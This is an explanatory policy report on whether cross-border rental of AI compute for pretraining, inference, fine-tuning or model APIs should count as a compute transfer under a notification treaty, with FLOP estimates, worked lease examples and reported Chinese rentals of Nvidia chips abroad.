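# Whether inference, fine-tuning and API access count as transfers of AI compute

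## What passes to the customer when AI compute is rented?

AI compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres that hold thousands of them. A company can buy its own chips or rent time on someone else's over a network, including from another country. A government that counts the chips entering a rival's territory will therefore miss the compute that the rival's companies rent abroad.

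States could agree to notify each other when AI compute is rented across borders. The agreement would have to define a transfer of compute, which here means an event in which a person in one state gains the use of AI computing capacity held in or by another. Renting ten thousand chips for half a year to build a new model looks like a clear case. Asking a chatbot in another country to fix a spreadsheet formula also uses foreign chips, but hardly anyone would want states to report it. Cases between these two are harder to classify.

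Renting AI compute involves up to three parties. The provider operates the chips and rents out their capacity. The customer rents chips or calls a model. Sometimes there is an API operator between them, which runs a model on chips it owns or rents and answers customers' requests over a network.

### A cluster in Malaysia

Reuters, in *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026), relayed a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, was working with a Southeast Asian firm called Aolani Cloud to deploy about 500 Nvidia computing systems in Malaysia, with roughly 36,000 B200 chips in total. The hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion if the plan goes through. The Decoder, in *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, distinguished this from smuggling because the chips stay in Malaysia and ByteDance uses their computing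 power there. Malaysia introduced a permit requirement in July 2025 to stop people moving such chips onward, but it doesn't apply to chips that stay in the country.

Data and trained models do move between the customer and the data centre. Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025) includes an account of Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models in data centres there. The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026) notes that Chinese firms can train a model in Southeast Asia and then run it in China on Chinese-made chips. The finished model is a file of numbers. At two bytes per number, a trillion-number model takes up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

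A customer who rents AI compute can send in data and get back a model while the hardware stays where it is. Whether they get a model depends on what they run on the chips.

### What the chips do

A language model consists of model weights, which are numbers learned in training and arranged in large matrices. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a forward pass, the computer turns the tokens into lists of numbers and multiplies these through one matrix after another to predict the next token. Training adds a backward pass. The computer compares the prediction with the actual next token, works back through the matrices to find how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

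Pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, creates a new model by starting with random weights and changing them at every step over a very large body of text.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, changing all or some of its weights. The result is an altered version of that model, or sometimes a small file of changes that is useless without the original.

Reinforcement learning (RL) involves both training a model and running it. The model makes attempts at a task, such as writing a proof or a piece of code, and a scoring procedure grades them. Training then adjusts the weights to make attempts like the better ones more likely. As with fine-tuning, this produces an altered model, but the chips spend much of their time generating attempts.

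Inference is running a trained model to get outputs. It needs only the forward pass and leaves the weights unchanged. The customer receives text, code, images or predictions.

### How much computing each takes

The usual measure of a computation's size is the number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, that it uses. Write $N$ for the number of parameters (the weights, for this purpose) and $D$ for the number of tokens in the training data. Then, to a good approximation,

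$$C_{\text{training}} \approx 6ND, \qquad C_{\text{inference}} \approx 2N \ \text{per token}.$$

The 2 comes from the forward pass. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition for each token. The 6 is this 2 plus another 4 for the backward pass, and the chapter *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, from the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, shows where the 4 comes from. Suppose a layer takes inputs $X$, multiplies them by weights $W$ and produces $Y = XW$. If $L$ is the error, the backward pass has to compute two things:

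$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = X^{T}\frac{\partial L}{\partial Y}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial X} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial Y}W^{T}.$$

The left-hand one is used to update this layer's weights. The right-hand one goes back to the preceding layer for use in its own calculation. Each is a matrix multiplication as large as the original one, so each adds another $2N$ per token across all the layers. The approximation appears in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and researchers still use it. *CWM* (2025), a report on a code-writing model, derives the same factor of 6 for each linear layer, and *ScAn-Bench* (2026) applies the approximation to estimate training compute.

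Pretraining a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ FLOP, and inference takes about $2N$ FLOP per token. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, pretraining takes about $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, while generating a thousand-token answer takes about $2 \times 10^{14}$, which is thirty billion times less. Inference compute matches pretraining compute once the model has processed $3D$ tokens, or 30 trillion in this case. No one can therefore tell from a FLOP total alone whether the compute was used for pretraining or inference.

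The same reasoning gives rough figures for the mixed cases, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL). Fine-tuning takes $6N$ operations per token if all the weights change, usually over far fewer tokens than pretraining. If most of the weights are frozen, the computer can skip calculating their gradients, and the figure falls towards $4N$. RL takes about $8N$ operations per token if the model learns from everything it generates, with $2N$ used to generate each token and $6N$ to learn from it.

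These formulas are rules of thumb. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only part of the network, and for them $N$ should count only the parameters a token activates. The formulas also leave out the compute used to relate each token to all the others in the text. How To Scale Your Model finds that this compute dominates training only in long texts, beyond about 64,000 tokens for a model whose layers are some 8,000 numbers wide. The backward pass does not always take twice as much compute as the forward pass. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, puts the ratio at 1:1 in a network's first layer and at up to 3:1 when the computer handles few examples at a time. None of this matters much for a treaty threshold, where an error of a factor of two is tolerable.

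### Who controls what

Customers can rent AI compute in several forms, which differ in how much the customer controls. The standard terms come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011) defines three service models. With infrastructure as a service, the customer gets processing, storage and networks and can run "arbitrary software" on them, including operating systems. With platform as a service, the customer deploys its own applications using languages and tools the provider supports, and the provider manages the operating system and storage. With software as a service, the customer uses an application that the provider runs, and controls at most a few settings.

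These definitions are older than today's AI industry and contain nothing about model weights. Applied to AI, they stretch over four kinds of offer.

A customer who rents **bare chips**, an arrangement called infrastructure as a service, chooses all the code and brings the data. The customer also holds the weights, in the sense that it can copy them out and delete them, even though they sit on the provider's disks. The provider ordinarily sees little. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) say in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers have billing information and basic technical data on hardware use, but could not check, for example, the type of training data without direct access to the customer's code and data.

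On a **managed training platform**, the customer still supplies the training code and data, but the provider manages the layers underneath, including the operating system and storage. This makes the provider better placed to read the data, whatever its contract allows. The customer can normally take the weights away at the end. For building a model, a managed platform differs from bare chips mostly in convenience. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, criticizes a US bill on these grounds for covering only infrastructure as a service, since the same companies could train the same model on a managed platform.

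In a **fine-tuning service**, the API operator chooses the code and owns the starting model. The customer uploads examples, which the operator can read, and adjusts some options. The operator then trains an altered version of the model, keeps the weights and lets the customer call the model through the API. If the operator lets the customer download the altered weights, the customer is in the same position as on a managed platform.

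With a **model API**, the customer sends requests and gets outputs. The operator chooses the code, holds the weights, and can read the requests and outputs unless it has taken technical steps to prevent that.

Fine-tuning services are hard to classify as either platforms or software. In NIST's later guidance, *Evaluation of Cloud Computing Services Based on NIST SP 800-145*, Simmon (2018) acknowledges that sorting services is "not always definitive". Simmon distinguishes platforms from extensible software by their main customers: platforms serve developers, and software serves end users. A fine-tuning service is a platform by that test, but it looks much more like software with settings when judged by how little the customer controls. IAPS would classify services that let a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" a model as platforms. Heim and colleagues instead use flexibility as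 the test, counting a company as a compute provider if customers can decide for themselves what the hardware does and excluding access to pre-configured models. A treaty that used the NIST categories would leave the classification of fine-tuning services open to the same dispute.

A single request can also involve two arrangements across three countries, as when an API operator in one country rents chips in a second and serves a customer in a third. The operator gains the use of foreign chips, while the customer gains the use of a model and may not know where it runs. Mell and Grance observe that cloud customers generally do not know the exact location of the resources they use, though they can sometimes specify a country.

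### Capacity, models and outputs

It helps to ask what the customer has once the job is over.

A customer who rents AI compute has the computing capacity only for as long as the rental lasts. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) call this "point-in-time computing power" and count it as an advantage over selling chips, since a provider can restrict it or shut it off at any stage, while a seller has no control over a chip after export. This advantage applies to the capacity but not to a model that the customer has already trained and copied out. Shutting off the chips in Malaysia would stop the next training run there, but the customer would still have the weights from the last one.

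Gaining a lasting model is therefore different from gaining computing capacity. Whoever holds the weights can run them elsewhere, alter them or pass them on, and needs only enough chips for inference.

Outputs last too, in that the customer keeps the text or code. To get an answer to a new question, though, the customer has to go back to the operator, which can refuse. (Two complications weaken this: outputs can serve as training data for another model, and an AI agent's outputs can include a great deal of finished work.)

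| Service layer | Computing capacity | Lasting model | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare chips (infrastructure) | Yes, for any software, until the rental ends | Yes, if the customer trains one | Yes |
| Managed training platform (platform) | Yes, within the provider's tools | Normally yes, if the customer can export the weights | Yes |
| Fine-tuning service (disputed) | Only through the operator's own training jobs | Use of an altered model; the operator keeps the weights | Yes |
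| Model API (software) | None that the customer can turn to other work | No | Yes |

The table gives the most that can pass at each layer. A customer who rents bare chips and only runs an existing model on them gets capacity and outputs but no new model. A drafter therefore needs to know both the layer and the workload to determine what passes to the customer.

### Notice, licence and ban

A notification duty requires a state to tell the other parties to an agreement about a specified event. It neither permits nor forbids the event, whereas a licence requirement means someone must ask first and may be refused, and a ban rules the event out entirely. This difference affects how broadly each rule can reasonably be drawn. A licence rule that covers too much holds up ordinary business, while an overly broad notification rule creates paperwork, some loss of commercial secrecy, and more work for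 the officials who must read the notices.

US export rules contain both kinds of requirement, and they measure size in aggregate TPP, the summed "total processing performance" of a group of chips. According to *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (The National Law Review, 2026), a rule of November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that gives companies headquartered in China and certain other countries access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or content to users, but companies must report using the exemption, according to *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), by the law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney. An earlier US rule, since rescinded, required notice before certain chip shipments of 3,200,000 aggregate TPP or more, according to the legal publisher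 JD Supra.

In these examples companies report to a government. Under a treaty, that government would also have to tell other governments. The information would have to come from the provider, which knows where its chips are and meters their use for billing. In 2023, Heim and Egan proposed something close to the domestic part of this arrangement. The US Department of Commerce would collect figures from cloud companies every six months on how much compute customers in each region had contracted. They expected the burden to be small because the companies already have the numbers.

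No agreement publicly reported by mid-November 2026 appears to require states to notify each other about rented AI compute.

The closest agreements deal with other matters. The United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains that month, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). It commits them to stronger safeguards against the theft and "illicit transfer" of sensitive AI technologies, according to Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?*, and to working groups on supply-chain weaknesses. An openly contracted rental that is lawful where the chips are located is neither theft nor obviously illicit. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed on a channel for warning each other of AI incidents, but a rental is not an incident. InfoCom's Greek report on the agreement, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα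 συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), noted that the two sides had left open which incidents would qualify and what they would share. VOA reported in November that the channel was not yet working.

Bilateral deals are harder to rule out because governments do not always publish the terms. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes multibillion-dollar US partnerships with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia that cover cloud infrastructure and chips. Deals of this type could include a reporting clause.

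Writing on verification mostly treats such agreements as a future possibility. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) surveys methods governments could use if they decide they want an agreement. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes compute as a promising basis for verification, since a single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips and few players would have to agree. That concentration would help inspectors count chips as they leave the factory, but not find out who rents them afterwards.

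## Why is renting for inference thought to transfer less than renting for pretraining?

Proposals for monitoring rented compute mostly target large training runs. Heim and Egan wanted providers to verify the identity of customers above a threshold, and supported setting it at $10^{26}$ operations of training compute. Below that, they wanted the US government to collect only regional totals. A notification duty with a similar threshold would cover the largest pretraining runs and leave out most inference. The case for treating inference as the lesser transfer depends on what the customer keeps when the lease ends, how hard the chips are to replace, and how good a model the customer already has.

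### A model outlasts the lease

A customer who has trained a model and copied it out keeps it when the provider shuts off the chips, and can use it for as long as it's worth using on any hardware that can run it. A customer who was only renting chips to run a chatbot has to find other chips to keep the chatbot running.

The hardware that runs a model can be much weaker than the chips that trained it. A company's domestic chips may be too few or too slow to train a model in a reasonable time but still run it well. Chinese companies that train their models in Southeast Asia and run them at home are therefore using foreign hardware for training, where it is hardest to replace.

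The advantage is temporary because models become outdated quickly. A model that led the field in 2024 would be unremarkable in 2026, so a company that lost access to foreign chips after one training run would keep its model but fall behind.

### Chips that have to work together

In pretraining, developers split each batch of text among thousands of chips. Each chip calculates how its share of the text should change the weights, and the chips then combine their results before starting the next batch. A large run repeats this many thousands of times, and one slow connection can delay all the chips. The customer therefore needs a large group of chips with very fast links between them, usually for weeks or months.

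Inference is much easier to divide than pretraining because each user's request can be processed separately. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 gigabytes, so it fits on two or three of Nvidia's H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each. A customer could run one copy in Malaysia and another in Germany with no link between them. If the customer lost one lease, it could replace the capacity with several small ones, which would not work nearly as well for a pretraining run.

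Chatbots have to answer promptly, which favours chips near their users, so some of the inference that a Chinese company rents abroad will serve customers abroad. Training involves no rapid back-and-forth with users, so companies can do it thousands of miles away, wherever land and power are cheap (Fortune, 2025). ByteDance earns a quarter of its revenue outside China, according to w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia*. Renting chips to answer questions from users in Indonesia adds to ByteDance's income but does little for anyone using AI in China.

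Pretraining can also be split across smaller clusters, though this slows it down and takes more engineering effort. The better developers get at splitting training runs, the less pretraining depends on a single conspicuous cluster. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) reports on the discussions of a working group at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Several members noted that if a customer could split a sensitive workload across roughly ten clusters, governments might have to set monitoring thresholds ten times lower.

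The quality of the customer's model also limits what the customer can gain from renting chips for inference. Running a poor model on more chips produces more poor text. Pretraining can give the customer a better model. How much this difference matters depends on which models the customer can get without training one.

### Ninety days on 758 chips

A worked example helps to show what these differences amount to. Take a lease of 758 H100s, which is about the size at which the US licence rule of November 2026 starts to apply. Assume that the lease runs for 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds, without interruption. Each chip has a peak speed of about $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. No real job reaches the peak, so assume a utilisation of 40%, a reasonable figure for a well-run training job. The total is

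$$758 \times (9.89 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.40 \times (7.78 \times 10^{6}) \approx 2.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

To turn this into a model, assume that the customer wants the lowest error for the compute it has. A common rule of thumb for such "compute-optimal" training is 20 tokens of data per parameter, so $D = 20N$ and

$$C \approx 6N \times 20N = 120N^2, \qquad N \approx \sqrt{\frac{2.3 \times 10^{24}}{120}} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{11}.$$

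That is a model of about 140 billion parameters. The table compares this with two other uses of the same chips.

| Use | Assumptions | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining for the whole lease | 40% utilisation; 20 tokens per parameter | A new model with about 140 billion parameters, trained on about 2.8 trillion tokens |
| One fine-tuning run | 40% utilisation; a 70-billion-parameter model; all weights change; 10 billion tokens | An altered model after about four hours |
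| Inference for the whole lease | 10% utilisation; the same 70-billion-parameter model | About 4 trillion tokens, read or written |

The fine-tuning run takes $4.2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, about 0.2% of what the lease could supply at 40% utilisation. The customer could finish it on the first morning and use the rest of the 90 days for something else.

The 10% utilisation figure for inference is the least certain assumption in the table. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the weights from memory, so its arithmetic units are idle much of the time. Utilisation depends on how many requests the operator processes together and how much of the work is reading long inputs, which is more efficient. At 5% the lease would yield 2 trillion tokens, and at 20% about 8 trillion. At 10%, each chip would produce roughly 700 tokens per second.

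Four trillion tokens over 90 days is about 46 billion a day, enough for 46 million exchanges of a thousand tokens each. Yet at 10% utilisation the chips perform only about $5.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. A rule that counted operations would treat the inference lease as a quarter the size of the pretraining lease, even though the customer had rented the same chips for the same time.

Lawmakers have often used $10^{25}$ and $10^{26}$ FLOP as thresholds for training runs. The pretraining run in the example uses about 23% of the lower threshold and 2.3% of the higher one. Under the same assumptions, reaching $10^{25}$ FLOP in 90 days would take about 3,250 H100s, and reaching $10^{26}$ would take about 32,500. Someone leasing 758 chips can therefore train a respectable model from scratch, but not one near the frontier in 2026.

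### What Chinese companies have rented

Reported leases are larger than this. The Shanghai start-up INF Tech gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Jakarta, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, says INF Tech used them to train AI systems for financial and scientific applications. He presents the lease as evidence that individual rentals may matter less than their total, because 2,300 chips are enough to fine-tune frontier models but "orders of magnitude" fewer than a company would need to train new ones.

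This probably understates what the chips can do. Each chip in these racks has about 2.5 times the peak 16-bit speed of an H100, so by that measure the cluster is nearly eight times as powerful as the one in the worked example. In 90 days at 40% utilisation it would supply about $1.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, well over the lower legal threshold. The cluster could pretrain a substantial model, though a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP would take more than sixteen months, too slow for a company racing the leading laboratories.

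The details of Tencent's lease are less clear. Tan describes a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for 15,000 B200 chips. The provider is Datasection. According to the Financial Times account quoted by Wccftech, the contracts give Tencent access to "a significant portion" of Datasection's 15,000 Blackwell processors, which may not be all of them. Not all of the chips seem to be B200s, since a news item reposted by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, divides the order into 5,000 B200s for Osaka and a first batch of 10,000 of the newer B300s for Sydney. Datasection described the user only as one of the world's largest cloud-service providers, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*. Such a company could use the chips to train or serve models, or rent the capacity out again.

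Later deals are bigger still. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that Tencent has agreed to lease 100,000 chips in Southeast Asia from the US company Oracle.

The most widely repeated estimate of how much US compute China rents is 670,000 H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip. IAPS uses this figure to argue that rented chips could raise China's computing power by about 60% in 2026. The figure comes from a newsletter post, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026), so the two publications amount to one estimate. King added up leases reported in the press to get 670,000, and treats it as a lower bound. For an upper bound, she started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and subtracted those that Chinese buyers, companies outside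 the cloud business and leading US laboratories hold or use, which left about 9 million that anyone could rent. She thinks the true number is probably close to the lower bound if the press reports are accurate, and mentions a simulation by analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk that estimated about 1 million.

The 60% figure depends on what counts as China's own compute, and it implies a base of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates how many chips were smuggled into China, imply that the country had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal purchases and domestic production by the end of 2025. King's base is close to this, which suggests that it excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is 660,000 H100-equivalents, a number easily confused with King's. Including them raises the base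 to nearly 1.9 million and cuts the boost from renting to around 35%. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated about 2.8 million based on demand, which would make the boost smaller still, though demand may include work that already runs on rented chips.

None of these totals separates pretraining from inference, and reports about individual companies describe both uses. Tan says that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on chips in Southeast Asia. According to The Decoder, ByteDance intends to use its Malaysian cluster for research and development and for serving customers. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, looked for clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell chips in Europe in 2026. Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia vetados* (2026) reports that two of CNBC's sources said Moonshot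 mainly wanted to serve its model to users, while a third also knew of interest in training. None of the sources said that it had closed a deal.

### The argument over the H20

Some people argue that inference matters more than this ranking implies, because inference capacity limits how much a country gets out of AI, whichever country trained the model. A state with an excellent model but few chips can give it to only a small number of analysts, engineers and officials. With more chips, it can use the same model across whole ministries and industries.

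The United States had a version of this argument in 2025 over the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) notes that early that year the H20 was below the performance threshold in US export controls. The threshold measured arithmetic speed, which was low on the H20. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the chip is six times less powerful than the H200, an improved version of the H100. However, its memory can deliver about 4 terabytes of data per second, slightly more than an H100's. The speed at which a model writes is often limited by how fast the chip can fetch weights from memory, so a chip can be poor at pretraining and still be good at inference.

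In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's notice to investors, the official reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The administration changed course in July. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the sales by saying that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Later that month, a group of national-security specialists objected in a letter to him. They argued that the H20 was built for inference, and that China would use inference chips for autonomous weapons and intelligence surveillance as well as for consumer products. Approvals stayed limited. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, later wrote that the H20 needed a licence and had received approval "in only limited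 quantities", as part of an argument against selling China a much stronger chip.

The two sides were partly talking about different properties of the H20. "Fourth-best" fairly describes its arithmetic performance but is a poor guide to how well it serves a model. A measure designed around training can miss much of a chip's inference capacity, so a treaty threshold set in aggregate TPP could understate it. The dispute doesn't settle how much that capacity is worth to a military. It also concerned chips for sale, which a buyer keeps. Worries about long-term deployment apply less to renting, because the provider can end the lease.

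Tan considers cloud compute more than sufficient for intelligence analysis, but thinks that autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions still need on-site chips. If an agency used a 70-billion-parameter model to read intercepted messages or documents of about a thousand tokens each, the 758 H100s in the worked lease could process about 46 million a day.

An intelligence service might not send such material abroad, because cloud providers can technically monitor what customers run, and Tan points out that US law lets the government collect intelligence on foreigners from US cloud companies. He also mentions at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that have sought restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries, so the risk does not deter everyone. Still, a careful service would keep its most sensitive work on chips at home and move less sensitive work elsewhere.

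### When the customer already has a strong model

The ranking of inference below pretraining looks different when the customer has the weights of a strong model. By 2026 almost anyone can get them, because several companies publish theirs. When Moonshot released its open-weight model Kimi K3 in July, it scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest systems from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

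A customer who used the 758-chip lease for pretraining would end up with a 140-billion-parameter model that would very probably be worse than one it could download for free. The model would last, but the customer would have little reason to use it. Exceptions include a company that needs a model trained on unusual data or wants to learn how to train one. Using the same lease for inference would give the customer trillions of tokens from a model close to the best available. A big mixture-of-experts model needs no more compute per token than the 70-billion-parameter model in the example if it activates about as many parameters, though each copy must be spread over more chips. For a lease of this size, inference therefore transfers more than pretraining.

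For much larger leases, renting for pretraining again transfers more than renting for inference. A customer that rents enough chips to exceed the compute used to train the best open models can build a model it couldn't download, which gives it both a lasting model and an advantage over others. The ranking therefore depends on the size of the lease relative to the training runs behind current open models, and the lease size at which it changes rises each time someone publishes a stronger open model.

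Moonshot's search for chips in Europe is consistent with this. It already had a strong model but was short of chips to run it. Around the time of Kimi K3's release, it suspended new subscriptions to save capacity for existing users, according to UA.News' *Moonshot AI sought access to Nvidia Blackwell chips in Europe*. Infobae reports that, according to one of CNBC's sources, there was a proposal for Moonshot to pay 30% to 50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer would. Moonshot is only one company, and it may have valued the chips for the subscription income they would bring. But inference was evidently a pressing need for Moonshot, and it was ready to look abroad for the chips.

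Renting for inference can also support training indirectly. Heim and Egan warned in 2023 that a country might outsource smaller computing tasks to free its domestic chips for training. For example, a company that uses half of its 10,000 domestic chips to serve users could move those users to equivalent rented capacity abroad, then train on all 10,000. The foreign provider would see only inference and could truthfully report it as such.

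How much renting chips for inference helps a company train at home depends on which chips it frees there. Some chips available in China are much better at inference than at training, so moving users off them would free capacity poorly suited to training. But chips of all kinds are scarce there. Tom's Hardware puts the supply of Chinese-designed AI chips in 2026 at up to 3.5 million, against demand of well over 5 million, so a company that frees some is unlikely to leave them idle. A notice that listed only the workload on the rented chips would omit any training that the lease made possible at home.

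## How much capability does fine-tuning on rented compute add?

A company that downloads a strong open-weight model can train it further instead of running it as it is or pretraining a worse one. Developers use "fine-tuning" for jobs that take an afternoon on a few chips and for jobs that take more compute than the original pretraining. One fine-tuning run took about four hours on the 758 H100s of the worked lease, which is little compared with pretraining.

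### Four jobs with one name

The lightest job is **low-rank adaptation**, or LoRA. It freezes the model's weights, adds the product of two thin matrices to each large matrix $W$, and trains only the thin ones:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ is 8,192 by 8,192, it holds 67 million numbers. If $B$ is 8,192 by 16 and $A$ is 16 by 8,192, together they hold about 262,000, or 0.4% as many. LoRA mainly saves memory. Training every weight of a 70-billion-parameter model takes roughly 16 bytes per weight, because the chips must also store gradients and running averages, and that fills fourteen H100s. A LoRA job on the same model can fit on three or four. LoRA saves much less arithmetic, about a third by the rule of thumb for frozen weights and at most 15% by the accounting in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026).

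In **full fine-tuning**, the customer typically supplies requests paired with good answers. The model learns to predict the answers token by token, and all its weights change.

**Continued pretraining** trains an existing model further on large amounts of text, often hundreds of billions of tokens in a new language or a specialised field such as code.

The customer's stock of text doesn't limit the size of a **large-scale RL** job, because the model produces its own training data. (These categories overlap. An RL job can train only LoRA weights, and many projects run several of the four in sequence.)

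Beam, an open-weight model that Reflection released in 2026, is a convenient reference point. The company pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Full fine-tuning uses about as much compute per token as pretraining, so dividing the number of fine-tuning tokens by the number of pretraining tokens gives the approximate ratio of fine-tuning compute to pretraining compute.

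| Job | Weights that change | Example | Size relative to Beam's pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | A small added set | 10 million tokens | Under 0.0001% |
| Full fine-tuning | All | 10 billion tokens | 0.04% |
| Continued pretraining | All | 974 billion tokens | 4% |
| Large-scale RL | Usually all | Beam's own RL run | About 220%, in chip-days |

The first two examples are hypothetical. The third is the main phase of continued pretraining in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a project on Indian languages. In the fourth, Reflection pretrained Beam on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips for 21.9 days, then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 GB300s for about four weeks.

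Few RL runs are that large. The Indian-language project used about 53,000 chip-hours for all its extra training, of which the RL run behind its released model took 763. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a project to teach models to reason in Cantonese, used most of its chip-hours on RL. Its main RL stage took 1,697 chip-hours, or 2,472 with failed attempts, while continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference training took 327 combined. The Indian-language project's figures leave out tests, retries and discarded runs, which a customer would also have to rent chips for.

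The largest published ratios of fine-tuning compute to base-model compute come from Cursor, a US company that makes a code editor. It built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026), a Cursor employee said that roughly a quarter of the pretraining came from the base model and Cursor did the rest, which would make Cursor's share three times Moonshot's. For the successor, Composer 2.5, Cursor says that additional training and RL made up 85% of the model's compute, nearly six times what went into the base. These are the company's own figures, and they don't separate continued pretraining from RL. Even so, "fine-tuning" evidently covers jobs that use anywhere from less than a millionth of the base model's pretraining compute to several times as much.

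### Inside one step of reinforcement learning

Each step of RL starts with a batch of tasks, for example 64 maths problems. If the current model makes 16 attempts at each, at 10,000 tokens per attempt, it generates about 10 million tokens across 1,024 attempts. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on an open model, gives an average slightly above 10,000 tokens per attempt for its reasoning models.

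A scoring procedure then grades the attempts. It may compare an answer with the known solution, run tests on a piece of code, or ask another model to judge. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describe a common way to turn the grades into a training signal. It compares each attempt's score $r$ with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores for the same problem:

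$$\hat{A} = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that avoids division by zero. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and score 1, and the others score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes an attempt's tokens more or less likely accordingly. If all 16 attempts fail, each gets zero, and the model learns nothing from 160,000 tokens that the chips have already generated.

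Finally, the system sends the new weights to the chips that generate attempts, and the next step begins.

By the rule of thumb, generation accounts for only a quarter of RL's arithmetic if the model learns from every attempt. But it usually takes more chip time than training because its utilisation is much lower. If utilisation is 5% in generation and 40% in training, generation takes 73% of the chip time. If generation's utilisation is 10% instead, it takes 57%. Developers also discard many attempts that would teach the model little. If the model learns from only half of all attempts, the 73% rises to 84%.

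Generation's measured share of the time per step varies about as much as this arithmetic suggests. Gholipour and colleagues collect earlier estimates of roughly 70%, 85% and over 90%, the last for tasks with long outputs. In their own tests, generation took 49%, rising to 58% when the model reasoned at greater length. In the first RL stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, which used little compute, generation took 37% of the time for the smaller model and 23% for the larger. In the second stage, with longer reasoning, the shares were 81% and 87%. The larger model's attempts averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few reached the 16,384-token limit and delayed the rest.

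Grading can also take a lot of time. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) trains one model to suggest ideas that help another solve problems. A typical training step took about 413 seconds, including 300 for the second model's attempts, 85 for judging them, and about 10 for updating the weights.

Developers therefore use more chips for inference than for training. Reflection used 3.9 to 5.4 inference chips for every training chip. For its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the Olmo team used 20 eight-chip machines for inference and 8 for training, and the training machines spent 75% of their time waiting for data. The team puts the ratio of inference to training at about five, but its numbers seem to imply ten (20 inference machines against the equivalent of 2 busy training machines). The same calculation does give the team's figure of 14 for the smaller model.

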